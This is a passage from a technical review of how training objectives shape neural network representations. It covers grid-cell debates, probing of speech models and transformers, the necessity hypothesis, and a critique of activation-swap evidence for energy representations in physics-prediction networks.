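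Hermann and Lampinen also compared whole layers. For each network, they measured how much the activations differed between every pair of images, then correlated these differences across networks. Two networks trained on shape had a similarity of 0.62, two trained on texture 0.41, and two untrained networks 0.62. Networks trained on different labels resembled each other less than they resembled an untrained network. Training on the three labels had moved the activations away from their random starting point in different directions.

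### The same position in different encodings

The objective includes the form in which the target is written, and a long dispute in neuroscience shows how much this can matter. Grid cells are neurons in a region of the mammalian brain called the entorhinal cortex. Each fires when the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice that covers the floor. They support path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. From 2018 on, several groups reported that artificial networks trained on path integration develop similar units. In one prominent example, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, reported hexagonal grid cells in recurrent networks whose activations could not be negative. (A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and carries its activations from one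 step to the next.)

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to test how general this result was. Each network received a starting position in a 2.2-metre square arena and the velocity at each step, and had to output its position over time. They varied the architecture, the optimiser and, most importantly, how the position was encoded. A position can be encoded as x and y coordinates, as a distance and a direction, or as a pattern across many output units, each of which responds most strongly at its own preferred place. Researchers liken such units to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot.

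Most of the networks learned to estimate their position to within 10 cm, but few contained even one unit that passed a lenient test for a hexagonal pattern. Such units appeared when each output unit's target was a narrow bump minus a wider one, which is positive at the unit's preferred place and negative in a ring around it. They didn't appear when the targets were ordinary coordinates, polar coordinates or simple Gaussian (bell-shaped) responses.

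The mathematics of the target explains much of this. As in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, the hidden layer first picks up the patterns in which the target varies most. Decompose the target into waves across the arena, with k the spatial frequency. A Gaussian bump of width σ contains a wave of frequency k with a strength proportional to

exp(−σ²k²/2)

which is greatest at k = 0, a constant with no pattern at all. Now subtract a bump that is twice as wide and has the same total. The strength becomes

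exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²)

This is zero at k = 0 and peaks near k = 0.96/σ, which corresponds to waves about 6.5σ long. Three such waves at 60° to each other add up to a hexagonal lattice. According to the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, nonnegative activations favour this combination over a square one. The lattice's spacing then follows from σ, which the researcher chose. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the spacing grew with σ. They also found that almost every network developed only one spacing, whereas an animal's grid cells come in several groups with different spacings.

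Small details of the target matter for the same reason. If the two bumps have equal heights instead of equal totals, the wide one's total is four times the narrow one's. With the narrow bump's total set to 1, the strength at k = 0 is −3, compared with about 0.3 at the peak, so the constant dominates. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, several papers described targets with equal heights, but their code used a difference of softmaxes, which is close to equal totals. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the equal-height version, no lattices formed. Lattices also disappeared when they made the output units more like real place cells, with varied widths and several preferred places each, although the networks estimated position just as well.

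Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that their earlier theory had predicted these results. In their account, grid cells emerge robustly when the theory's conditions hold and not otherwise. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the theory concerns the training targets and has little to do with path integration. They pointed out that Sorscher, Mel and colleagues had obtained grid-like units in a feedforward network that receives no velocity input.

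They also disputed the effect's robustness. The reply had shown grids for bump widths between 11 and 13 cm. They tested widths from 8 to 20 cm and again found that small changes could remove the grids, even in networks as large as those in the reply. Code released in support of simple Gaussian targets did produce lattices, but these were square and depended on heavy dropout and particular training settings.

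Both sides therefore accept that the encoding of the target affects whether grid-like units form. They disagree about how narrow the conditions are and whether path integration explains the units. In their review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) partly agree with each side. They think the brain could use finely tuned settings, so they don't consider the need for them a fatal objection. They see a bigger problem in the fact that a plain Gaussian fits real place cells better than a bump with a negative ring does.

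In Dorrell and Whittington's account, path integration matters for a different reason than originally claimed. Models that only encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal patterns, but their orientations fall into two groups 30° apart, which experiments don't find in animals. Adding path integration aligns the patterns. Each cell's pattern then differs from its neighbour's only by a shift, so the active cell and the animal's movement determine which cell should become active next. To get several groups with different spacings, a model also needs an objective that rewards a nonlinear encoding of position. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that path integration, a nonlinear position code and biological constraints on activity together account for most of the main observations.

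Networks without grid-like units tracked position about as well as those with them, so a probe for position would have missed most of what is in dispute. The networks differed in how individual units divided up the space. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude more generally that when a task requires a few underlying variables, networks are likely to represent those variables, but the task seldom determines how the representation is distributed across thousands of units.

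### Speech networks with different training goals

A quantity can be easy to decode and still make up very little of a layer, like x₂ in the two-input network. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, found a similar mismatch in a widely used speech network, wav2vec2, by reversing the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from a list of known features, such as the sound's acoustic properties, the speech sound being uttered and the identity of the speaker. They then remove one set of features, refit the probe and see how much worse it does:

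contribution of a feature set = R²(all features) − R²(all features except that set)

A feature set contributes nothing if the others can replace it, even if it is easy to decode. The measure therefore separates a feature from others that vary with it, provided those are on the feature list.

Shen and colleagues compared three versions of the network with 12 layers and 768 activations per short slice of audio. The first was trained only on unlabelled recordings. The second was one that others had trained further to recognise speech, and the third they trained themselves to identify speakers. In the first version, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer and the speech sound with 70.3%, with all classes weighted equally. But the encoding probe gave the opposite ranking, with speech sounds and acoustics each contributing more than the speaker.

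Further training changed the two scores differently. In the upper layers of the speech-recognition network, speech sounds contributed more than in the original and speaker identity contributed less, though a probe could still identify speakers above the baseline. In the upper layers of the speaker network, removing speaker identity from the list left almost all of the variance unexplained, while removing speech sounds made hardly any difference. Yet a probe could still decode speech sounds there above the baseline.

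The upper layers of the speaker network resemble the collapsed layers in Andriopoulos and colleagues' regression networks. The data may have exaggerated this resemblance. Shen and colleagues trained and probed the speaker network on the same 100-hour collection, so it had already learned to separate the voices they tested it on. A speaker network from another source, trained on a different collection, looked much like the original network before the extra training when they analysed it in the same way. They suggest that the different recordings or the details of the extra training could explain this. Training can therefore change two networks by different amounts even when they nominally share an objective.

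Comparisons between features need more caution than comparisons between networks, because a feature set with more dimensions tends to explain more variance. When Shen and colleagues cut their word features from 100 dimensions to 25, the measured contribution fell to about 57% of its original value. Comparing two networks on the same features avoids this problem, and this is the comparison relevant to training objectives. Like other probes, the encoding probe cannot establish whether the network uses a feature.

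### Do networks converge when they train on many tasks?

All of these experiments found that changing the target changes the activations. By contrast, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024 that networks trained on diverse data come to represent the world in similar ways, even when their architectures differ or when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Park tested one mechanism they proposed for it, the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the more tasks a network has to solve, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them, so networks that solve more tasks have fewer ways to differ.

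Any network that solves tasks A and B also solves A, so the solutions to both form a subset of the solutions to A alone. This narrowing can make networks represent the same quantities even when they share no task. In a linear example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent with equal variance, and the weights are as small as accurate output permits. A network that outputs only x₁ and another that outputs only x₁ + x₂ each need one hidden direction, and the CKA between them is 0.5. With a second target each, one network outputs x₁ and x₂, and the other outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. They still share no target, but both hidden layers must carry the same two quantities with equal strength, so the CKA is 1.

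Training on more tasks makes two networks' representations more similar only if the tasks depend on the same underlying quantities. In the example, if one network outputs x₁ and x₂ while the other outputs two independent quantities, x₃ and x₄, their CKA is 0. Cities on a map meet the condition because two coordinates determine every answer.

Park trained networks on pairs of the seven tasks and found much higher similarity. In his main comparison, at layer 5, every score between networks trained on different pairs was above 0.84. Networks trained on the same pair from different random starts scored at least 0.89, so the random start also mattered less. To rule out shared tasks as the cause, Park averaged only over networks with no task in common. In layers 4 to 6, similarity rose from one task to two and then levelled off at about 0.85, while in layer 3 it was still rising at three tasks.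 No network had learned the crossing task alone, but networks could learn it alongside any other task. Park suspects that training on the other task produces the coordinates that crossing depends on.

In a network trained on all seven tasks, the world map appeared in the directions of largest variance without any probe. The coordinates were also decodable after training on a single task, but with all seven they dominated the activations. Shen and colleagues draw the same distinction between what a probe can find in a layer and how much of the layer that information explains.

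These results support the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, though a narrowing of the set of possible solutions may not fully explain them. A single task was usually enough to make both coordinates decodable, so the second task can't have worked by supplying a missing coordinate, as it does in the linear example. Learning two tasks together also removed the threads, arcs and fragments, for reasons Park leaves open.

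The difference may come partly from the amount of distinct data. Every network trained on 42 million rows in total, drawn from one million distinct rows per task, so a two-task network trained on two million distinct rows 21 times each, and a single-task network trained on one million 42 times each. Training a single-task network on two million distinct rows would show how much this matters. Park argues that performance can't explain the difference, because the single-task networks also reached high accuracy.

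He also found signs that the agreement was incomplete. He invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, which he called Atlantis, and trained the seven-task network further on questions about them. If the network had a single shared map, learning where these cities lie from one kind of question should let it answer the other kinds. Training on angles substantially improved the other tasks, but training on distances helped only with distances. When Park combined distance with another task, the network often did worse on the remaining tasks than after training on the better of the two alone. A probe fitted to the old cities then misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as when distance was left out. Including Atlantis from the start removed the problem, so the cities' location didn't cause it.

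Distance was also the task whose single-task networks had looked least like the others. More generally, the similarity of two single-task networks partly predicted how well new cities carried over between those tasks in the seven-task network. Park stresses that this is a correlation, but it suggests that the original tasks leave traces that a high CKA between multitask networks doesn't reveal. A network with twice as many activations per layer behaved the same way. Park cites Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), who question the optimistic view more broadly and argue that representations in deep networks may be fractured.

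Networks can also score as highly similar even when one represents a feature that the other doesn't. When Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to output both the easy and the hard feature of their binary lists, its activations closely resembled those of a network that had learned only the easy one, because the easy feature dominated the comparison. A CKA of 0.85 between multitask networks could reflect a large shared map alongside smaller differences. Park's experiments also used only one small architecture and one kind of data, whereas the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about agreement across architectures and across images and text.

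Both views can hold because they concern networks under different amounts of constraint. Huh and colleagues describe networks that must serve many purposes at once, whereas most of the experiments that found clear differences used a narrow target, such as a colour, a speaker or a single geometric relation. The important factor for a given network is how many independent constraints its target places on the same underlying quantities. A target with many numbers may still impose few independent constraints if those numbers are nearly identical, like the four runtimes in Rangamani and Unal's data.

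## Do networks also keep quantities their objective does not need?

A target's constraints determine what a network must represent, but not whether it represents anything else. In 2026 one researcher proposed the necessity hypothesis, that a probe can decode a feature from a network's activations if and only if predicting the target requires that feature.

If there is no limit on the probe's complexity, the second half of this claim is false for practically every transformer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never give a transformer language model the same activations at the last token. The distance between any two prompts' activations is a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. Some weights separate the two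 prompts, so randomly drawn weights do too, with probability one. Gradient descent preserves this, because its steps can't squeeze a region with volume into a set that has none.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last token's activations in a language model determine the whole prompt, and so every feature of it, both before and after training. Their proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, but they also compared billions of pairs of prompts in six language models and found no two prompts with the same activations. Testing the necessity hypothesis therefore requires a limited probe and an untrained network for comparison.

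### Two predictions fixed in advance

The researcher trained small transformers, with 0.27 to 13 million weights, to predict the next token in seven kinds of data, including Othello games, Bach's music, flight records, mazes and web server logs. Other networks were trained on copies of the data with tokens shuffled either within each sequence or across the whole collection. A probe that scores almost as well on those networks mostly detects which tokens occur, not how they are arranged. The main score was how much more accurate the probe was on the trained network than on an untrained one, averaged over five random starts.

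The early results mostly fitted the hypothesis. In Othello, the next legal move depends on the board, and probes for the contents of its squares gained 0.344. In the music, the author judged that predicting the next pitch doesn't require the beat within the measure, and the probe for the beat gained only 0.006. The author made that judgment after seeing the result, but published predictions for the mazes and the web logs before training the networks.

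The network predicted the next step of a route through a maze of 8 × 8 cells. This requires the current cell and the goal but not the starting cell, so the author predicted that a probe for the starting cell would gain at most 0.10 late in the route. It gained 0.152, with an accuracy of about 20% against 5% for the untrained network, so the starting cell was only faintly decodable. Some of the gain may also reflect correlation, because the current cell and the number of steps taken together narrow down where the route began.

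The author then proposed a fallback explanation, that attention copies features of individual input tokens forward whether or not later predictions need them. If so, the gain on the web logs should be at least 0.10 for the size of a session's first response, which a single token contains. It should be at most 0.10 for the number of large responses so far, which the network would have to add up over many tokens. The measured gains were 0.168 and 0.291, respectively, so only the first prediction held.

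That count tends to rise with position in the session, and trained networks represent position more sharply than untrained ones. The author therefore ran two separate controls, one that probed only at the fifth position and one that removed the part of the count that position explains. The gain was still 0.220 under the stricter control.

The count may have helped the network predict the next response, although the study's results are evidence against this. Suppose each session has its own fixed probability of a large response, and all probabilities are equally likely beforehand. After k large responses out of n, the best estimate of the probability that the next one is large is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 29% after one in five and 71% after four in five. The network would need the count to make this estimate. But the study's networks predicted shuffled logs about as well as real ones, so earlier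 requests seem to help little.

Copying might also explain more than the author assumed. Attention that averages over earlier tokens produces the fraction of large responses, and if the position is known, that fraction determines the count.

The first half of the hypothesis also failed once, because the author expected a distance feature in the maze network and didn't find one. The author devised the copying account to explain the starting cell, so that case doesn't count as a success, and the account has only one real success. The author gave it about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test. The study is small, relied heavily on an AI system for its code, and has not been peer reviewed. Its failed predictions are still informative, because the author could not reinterpret them afterwards.

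### Which predictions count?

The maze prediction treated a feature as unnecessary if the next token doesn't depend on it. But a transformer trains on the error at every position, and later positions can read the activations of earlier ones. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the training signal for a feature at one position into three parts:

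- In direct learning, the feature helps predict the next token.
- In pre-caching, the feature helps predictions at later positions, which read it through attention.
- In circuit sharing, the feature is useful at another position, and because every position uses the same weights, the network computes it here too.

Rofin and colleagues isolated the last two with an artificial task. A network reads ten random tokens from an alphabet of three and must then produce the tokens that most often followed the letter A. During the random part, knowing that the previous token was A doesn't help predict the next one, but this feature could still be decoded from normally trained networks. It was weakest when the researchers stopped later errors from training earlier activations, which prevents pre-caching, and also used separate weights for the two parts of the task. Without pre-caching, the networks couldn't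 learn the task.

Need can be defined exactly in Othello, where a disc is useless for the next move if flipping its colour leaves the set of legal moves unchanged. Probes recovered useless discs better than chance but less well than useful ones, and the gap grew in deeper layers. Rofin and colleagues then retrained the network from the same random start and measured how much each part of the training signal moved the network towards its final representation. For useless discs, the effect of the direct part was indistinguishable from zero, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed. This analysis used a single training run.

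Much of what looks unnecessary at one position may therefore be useful at another. In the maze, the starting cell is the current cell at the first step, so the network needs it there. A network that receives one state of a pendulum and outputs the next has no other positions, so neither pre-caching nor circuit sharing can cause it to represent the pendulum's energy.

### Sentence encoders that never needed tense

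Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested the same question earlier, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one network on the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, and a second on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Tense never varies in the first set, so it can't help a network classify those pairs. They then probed both networks for tense on new sentences.

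The probe was about equally accurate on both networks. With an encoder that sums a sentence's word vectors, it reached 82.2% after past-tense training and 82.4% after mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing. Three recurrent encoders gave similar results, with differences of at most two points. Ravichander and colleagues found the same pattern when they probed for whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

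Most of this tense information came from the objective used to train the encoders' initial word vectors on large amounts of text, rather than from the task under study. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy dropped to between 61% and 64%, again with little difference between the two training sets.

The selected pairs are a weak test of whether training removes useless information, because training does not push a network to ignore tense if tense never varies in the data. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. They trained a network to classify whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The network solved the task perfectly, yet a classifier trained on separate data could detect c from the network's activations with 90.3%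 accuracy. Accuracy was 100% when c appeared only in the pairs with matching first letters, and in all of them, so that its presence predicted the answer. Smaller encoders solved the task equally well but retained less information about c.

They also tried to remove the information about c by training the encoder to defeat a classifier that predicted c. That classifier's accuracy fell to about chance, but a new one trained on the same activations still reached at least 94%, so the encoder had kept c in a form the first classifier couldn't detect. None of these experiments included a fully untrained encoder, so they can't show how much of the information about c came from the architecture alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) still cites the study for the distinction between information that a network contains and information that it uses.

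### A summary of the input, or the input again?

A useful quantity can also be decodable from a layer because the layer passes on input from which a probe can compute it. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, devised a test for this using cue combination, the task of estimating one quantity, z, from two noisy sources. Each source is a group of 50 simulated neurons. Each neuron fires randomly, but most often when z is near its preferred value, and the strength of each group's response varies from trial to trial. The network receives the 100 spike counts, has one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units, and is trained to estimate z with the smallest squared error.

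The spikes determine a posterior, the probability distribution over z given what the network has received. If the neurons' response curves are equally wide and cover the range evenly, and all values of z are equally likely beforehand, the posterior is a normal distribution with

mean = Σ nᵢcᵢ / Σ nᵢ and variance = σ² / Σ nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of spikes from neuron i, cᵢ is its preferred value and σ is the width of the response curves. With σ = 10, 20 spikes leave a standard deviation of 2.2 and 80 spikes leave 1.1. The training error rewards only the mean. But computing the mean involves dividing by the total spike count, which also fixes the variance, so a network could make its uncertainty decodable as a by-product.

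Orhan and Ma (2016), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, concluded that such networks encode the posterior's width. They froze a trained hidden layer and connected it to a larger network with a third source. Weighting three sources correctly requires information about how reliable the first two were, and the larger network did this with little loss of information. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a hidden layer that only copied the spike counts would also have passed this test.

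They therefore fitted two flexible probes to each network, one to output the posterior and one to reconstruct all 100 spike counts. Many spike patterns lead to the same posterior, so if a layer holds a task-specific summary, the first probe should succeed and the second should fail. If the layer only re-encodes the input, both should succeed. For comparison, they built one network whose hidden layer copies the input and another whose hidden layer encodes only the posterior.

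The trained networks mostly resembled the copying network. The posterior could be decoded from them, but they had discarded no more of the input than the copying network had. The same was true in a second task, where each group responded to its own quantity and the network had to output the sum of those quantities. There, a linear probe came closer to matching the flexible probe than it did in the copying network. But the gap between the probes was no smaller than in untrained networks, so training had not made the posterior easier to decode linearly.

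In one condition, the networks were trained only on weak responses and tested on stronger ones. Especially in cue combination, they first made the posterior decodable and then gradually lost information about the input. They ended up resembling a network that represents the mean but uses the same uncertainty on every trial. This is closer to what the necessity hypothesis predicts, since the output requires only the mean.

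A layer of 200 units has room for all 100 inputs, and discarding any of them does not reduce the squared error. When Kalburge and Lengyel narrowed the layer to as few as six units, the networks lost input information, but they also estimated z less accurately and no longer tracked their uncertainty. An earlier report of this work, *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), varied the scale of the initial weights and found most networks close to the copy at every scale. This does not rule out leftover random features, because the smallest variance was 0.01, not far below the common default of 0.02 for ReLU layers with 100 inputs.

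Requiring the input probe to fail also makes the result depend on how flexible the probe is. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that a strong enough probe would succeed on practically any transformer, however well the transformer summarised its input.

### Less readable without being removed

Training can still make an unnecessary quantity harder to read. Hermann and Lampinen's image networks, for example, suppressed features that their labels did not depend on. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports that training made some quantities easier to read and others harder within the same networks. For a sum that the task needed, a linear probe's accuracy on new boards rose from 26–37% before training to 97–98% afterwards. For four sums that the task needed less, the accuracy of a probe with one hidden layer fell from about 60% to 38%. The paper interprets this decline as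 the sums becoming harder to read, not as their removal.

A network can suppress a quantity even when its objective doesn't penalise it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a small network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs. They continued training it on every output except one, so no error term measured that output's feature. The feature's contribution still weakened, because it shared activations with other features and interfered with their reconstruction. More flexible predictors could still detect the feature.

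Networks probably discard unnecessary information reliably only if the objective penalises it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) examined networks with an intermediate layer that is supposed to contain only concepts chosen by people, such as an object's shape. Most designs retained other information about the input, and only the one that explicitly penalised this information removed it consistently.

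### How to tell the explanations apart

Once a feature has proved useless at every position, four explanations remain for why a probe can still find it. Each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What should be observed |
|---|---|
| Copying | Even a random token inserted into the input is decodable later, and blocking attention to it removes the score |
| Correlation with a needed feature | A probe given only the needed feature scores equally well, and the score disappears on data where the two vary independently |
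| Leftover random features | The untrained network scores at least as well, and smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay lower the score |
| By-product of computation | The score rises as the network learns the task, and exceeds that of the same kind of probe given only the needed feature |

The last row applies to the two ReLU units that pass on a velocity ω and, as a by-product, let a linear probe recover ω². Replacing them with linear units would leave the output unchanged, but the probe could no longer recover ω².

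Swapping activations along the probe's direction helps distinguish correlation from the other three. If the probe finds a useless quantity only through its correlation with a needed one, its direction is the needed quantity's direction. Swapping along it changes the output, which looks like evidence that the network uses the useless quantity. In the ReLU example, a swap along |ω|, the sum of the two units, does not change the output. Swapping a copied or leftover feature should also have no effect, unless its direction overlaps with something the network uses.

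For the maze, the most direct test would be to probe for the starting cell only among routes that share the same current cell, goal and number of steps. If the gain disappeared, correlation with those quantities would explain it. If it remained, researchers could then block attention to the starting cell's token. For the web logs, they could train a network on artificial sessions in which each response's size is independent of all earlier ones. If a probe for the running count still scored 0.2 higher than on an untrained network, the count's usefulness for prediction could not explain the gain.

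## Does a network trained to predict the next state represent energy, and does it use it?

A probe may find a representation of energy in a network that receives one state of a pendulum and outputs the next. That representation could be left over from the random starting weights, a by-product of computing the next state, or something the prediction relies on. Liao and Cao's July 2026 preprint is the most direct attempt to find out which. They conclude that energy can be decoded almost perfectly from next-state networks, but that the prediction doesn't use it. They also claim that the direction in the activations that encodes energy starts to affect the output as soon as the objective rewards energy.

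### The experiment

Liao and Cao simulated six physical systems and trained small networks, each with fewer than 100,000 weights and no built-in physics, to predict one step ahead. Most were plain feedforward networks that receive a single state. For the pendulum they also trained a recurrent network and a small transformer, which read a short history of states. They then froze each network, chose the hidden layer where a linear probe for the conserved quantity scored best, and swapped activations along the probe's direction between random pairs of base and donor states. For each pair they recorded the change in the output after one prediction, Δg, and the difference in energy between donor and base, ΔE. Over many pairs they computed the correlation

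τ = cov(Δg, ΔE) / (sd(Δg) · sd(ΔE))

A τ of 1 means the output moves in exact proportion to the energy difference, and a τ of 0 means the two have no linear relation. As controls, Liao and Cao repeated the procedure with a random direction and with a probe fitted to shuffled energies, both of which should give a τ of about 0.

They applied the swap to two outputs. One was the network's own next-state prediction, reduced to the output coordinate most sensitive to the conserved quantity. The other came from a readout head, a small model trained on the frozen activations to output the conserved quantity or a quantity determined by it. For the pendulum, the head outputs the turning point, which is arccos(−E/g) for unit mass and length.

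For the feedforward pendulum network, averaged over ten random starts, the probe's R² was 1.00. The swap gave a τ of −0.01 for the next state and +0.97 for the turning point. The other systems, with five random starts each, followed the same pattern:

| System and quantity | Numbers in the state | Probe R² | τ, next state | τ, readout head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy | 2 | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
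| Pendulum, energy (recurrent network) | 2 | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.79 |
| Pendulum, energy (transformer) | 2 | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.70 |
| Electrical LC circuit, energy | 2 | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Central force, angular momentum | 4 | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Wave equation, energy | 32 | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Kepler orbit, energy | 4 | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Kepler orbit, angular momentum | 4 | 0.99 | +0.04 | +0.35 |

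The systems in these rows are less varied than they look. The central-force particle and the Kepler orbit obey the same inverse-square law, and the LC circuit, in which charge flows back and forth between a capacitor and a coil, obeys the equation of a mass on a spring. Two bodies that attract each other under an inverse-square law move along regular curves, so the Kepler system is not chaotic. The lower score for decoding its energy therefore needs an explanation other than chaos, which is the reason Liao and Cao give.

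The table leaves out linear momentum, the sum of mass times velocity, which did affect the next-state prediction. Liao and Cao treat it as a separate case and report a τ of −1.02 for it in one system. A correlation cannot be below −1, so at least this value is not the correlation they define.

### Does the readout head respond by construction?

The high values in the last column follow almost directly from the high probe scores. Suppose the probe is perfect, so that w·h + b = E. The component of the activations along the unit vector û is then (E − b)/‖w‖, and swapping it changes the activations by û·ΔE/‖w‖. If the readout head is linear and computes a·h + c, its output changes by

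Δg = (a·û / ‖w‖) ΔE

This is a fixed multiple of ΔE, so τ is exactly 1 whenever a·û is positive. If a head has learned the same weights as the probe, its output changes by exactly ΔE. The calculation depends on only one property of the network, that energy is linearly decodable, which the probe had already established.

A nonlinear head can read energy from other combinations of activations and so respond less regularly to the swap. That may be why the LC circuit has a τ of only +0.31 despite a probe score of 0.99. The turning point is also a curved function of energy, which keeps τ somewhat below 1.

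In most of their comparisons, Liao and Cao trained a new head while keeping the network's own weights frozen. These comparisons show that the same activations can serve two outputs, one of which depends on the energy direction, but not how training the whole network on energy would change its activations. This also limits the evidence for their claim that a direction becomes causally important the moment the training objective rewards the conserved quantity.

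Liao and Cao address the objection that their reasoning is circular. They argue that the comparison is clean because the activations stay fixed and only the requested output differs between the two measurements. They add that the difference between the two τ values predicted which networks fail on unfamiliar data in a separate experiment with twelve networks, which a tautology could not do. That is a reasonable defence of τ as a diagnostic tool, but it doesn't make the pendulum head's response any less expected.

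They also looked for energy without a probe. They fitted a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses activations as combinations of many learned features, to a pendulum network with 16 hidden units trained on an energy-related target. One feature had a correlation of 0.84 with the conserved quantity, and removing it changed the output about seven times as much as removing a random feature. This suggests that the energy direction is not an artifact of the probe. But a network that has to output energy or the turning point must contain such a direction, so testing the disputed claim would require the same search in a network trained to predict the next state.

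### How strong is the response?

The size of the pendulum head's response depends heavily on how Liao and Cao measured it. For their statistical tests they used what they call a conservative estimator, which also swaps a single direction. It gave a correlation of +0.173 (95% confidence interval +0.061 to +0.284) for the pendulum head, instead of +0.97. The energy difference therefore explains about 3% of the variance in the output change under the conservative estimator and 94% under the other. For angular momentum in the central-force system, the conservative estimator gave +0.733 instead of +1.00.

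Both values from the conservative estimator differ significantly from zero. Liao and Cao report p = 0.0033 (1/301) for each, the smallest value a test with 300 random shuffles can produce. The next-state values were about −0.01 for both systems. The contrast between the two outputs therefore holds under the conservative estimator, but there is little basis for calling the pendulum head's response nearly perfect.

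Width matters as well. When Liao and Cao varied the number of hidden units in a pendulum network with an energy-related head, they measured:

| Hidden units | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| τ of the head | +0.36 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.37 | +0.19 |

They attribute the decline at 32 and 64 units to redundancy, which a swap along one direction can't fully overwrite. In four of the systems, the rest of the network restored between 76% and 99.9% of a swap's effect within one step.

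If redundancy can reduce a head's response from +0.70 to +0.19 in a network that must output something energy-related, it can also hide the use of energy in a next-state network, so a response of zero there doesn't rule out that use. Liao and Cao checked for this in the pendulum's next-state network by swapping 5 and 16 dimensions at once, in two different layers, and the effect remained about as small as for random directions. They report no such check for the other systems' next-state networks.

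### What a τ of zero can hide

τ measures only whether the output moves in proportion to the energy difference, so it can be zero even when the swap changes the output a lot. Liao and Cao, however, interpret a τ near zero to mean that the swap leaves the prediction essentially unchanged.

Suppose that, contrary to the paper's conclusion, a network did compute the pendulum's next velocity from its energy, angle and direction of motion. For two base states at the lowest point, one with ω = 1 and the other with ω = −1, replacing the energy with that of a pendulum at rest at 60° raises it by 4.4. The predicted velocity then rises from about 1 to 3.13 in the first case and falls from about −1 to −3.13 in the second. If the sample contains as many swings to the left as to the right, these changes cancel in the correlation, so τ would be close to zero even though the prediction depends strongly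 on the energy.

Every quantity in the table has the symmetry that produces this cancellation. When all the state variables change sign, the energy or angular momentum stays the same, but each predicted coordinate changes sign. If the data contain mirror-image states about equally often, τ for a single predicted coordinate would be near zero even if the whole layer were replaced, which would make the prediction the donor's. The swaps of 5 and 16 dimensions have the same problem, because Liao and Cao evaluated them with a regression slope, which cancels in the same way. They give nearly the same explanation when they attribute the null results to the lack of any linear relation between these quantities and the output.

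How much this matters depends on how balanced their samples were and how they reduced the prediction to one coordinate. They could avoid the problem with a small change to the measurement, by calculating the energy of the predicted state before and after the swap and correlating the difference with ΔE. In the example, the predicted energy would move all the way to the donor's in both cases, so τ would be 1.

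Another safeguard is to report how far the output moves, whatever the direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, do this by averaging the absolute change. Their experiments also reveal a different way for a swap to fail, in which the network uses a quantity but the probe has found the wrong direction. They split the activations into uncorrelated directions and derived the weight that a linear probe gives to each one:

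weight = covariance with the quantity / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. If one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and a very faint one has a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.0001, their weights without a penalty are 0.5 and 100. The probe's direction is then almost entirely the faint one, so swapping along the probe's direction barely changes the layer. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.01.

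Emneby and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on sequences whose next symbol depends on hidden states. The network needs the probabilities of those states to predict the next symbol well, so it should use them. A probe without a penalty decoded these probabilities more accurately than a penalised one, but editing the activations along the unpenalised probe's directions produced about a hundred times more error in the output. In the language model Llama-2-7B, swapping one person's birth year for another's along the unpenalised direction was no better than making no change, while swapping along a penalised direction roughly halved the error.

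Liao and Cao's probe penalises large weights, but they chose its settings by cross-validation, based on how well it decodes held-out data. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of the swap, because a faint direction, along which activations vary little, can decode well on new data even if the network doesn't use it. Simulated physics has no measurement noise, so cross-validation will probably select a weak penalty. Scaling each unit to the same variance doesn't solve the problem, since combinations of units can still be faint. The readout heads can't rule out that the probe relies on a direction the network doesn't use, because a head trained on the same activations can also learn to amplify a faint direction.

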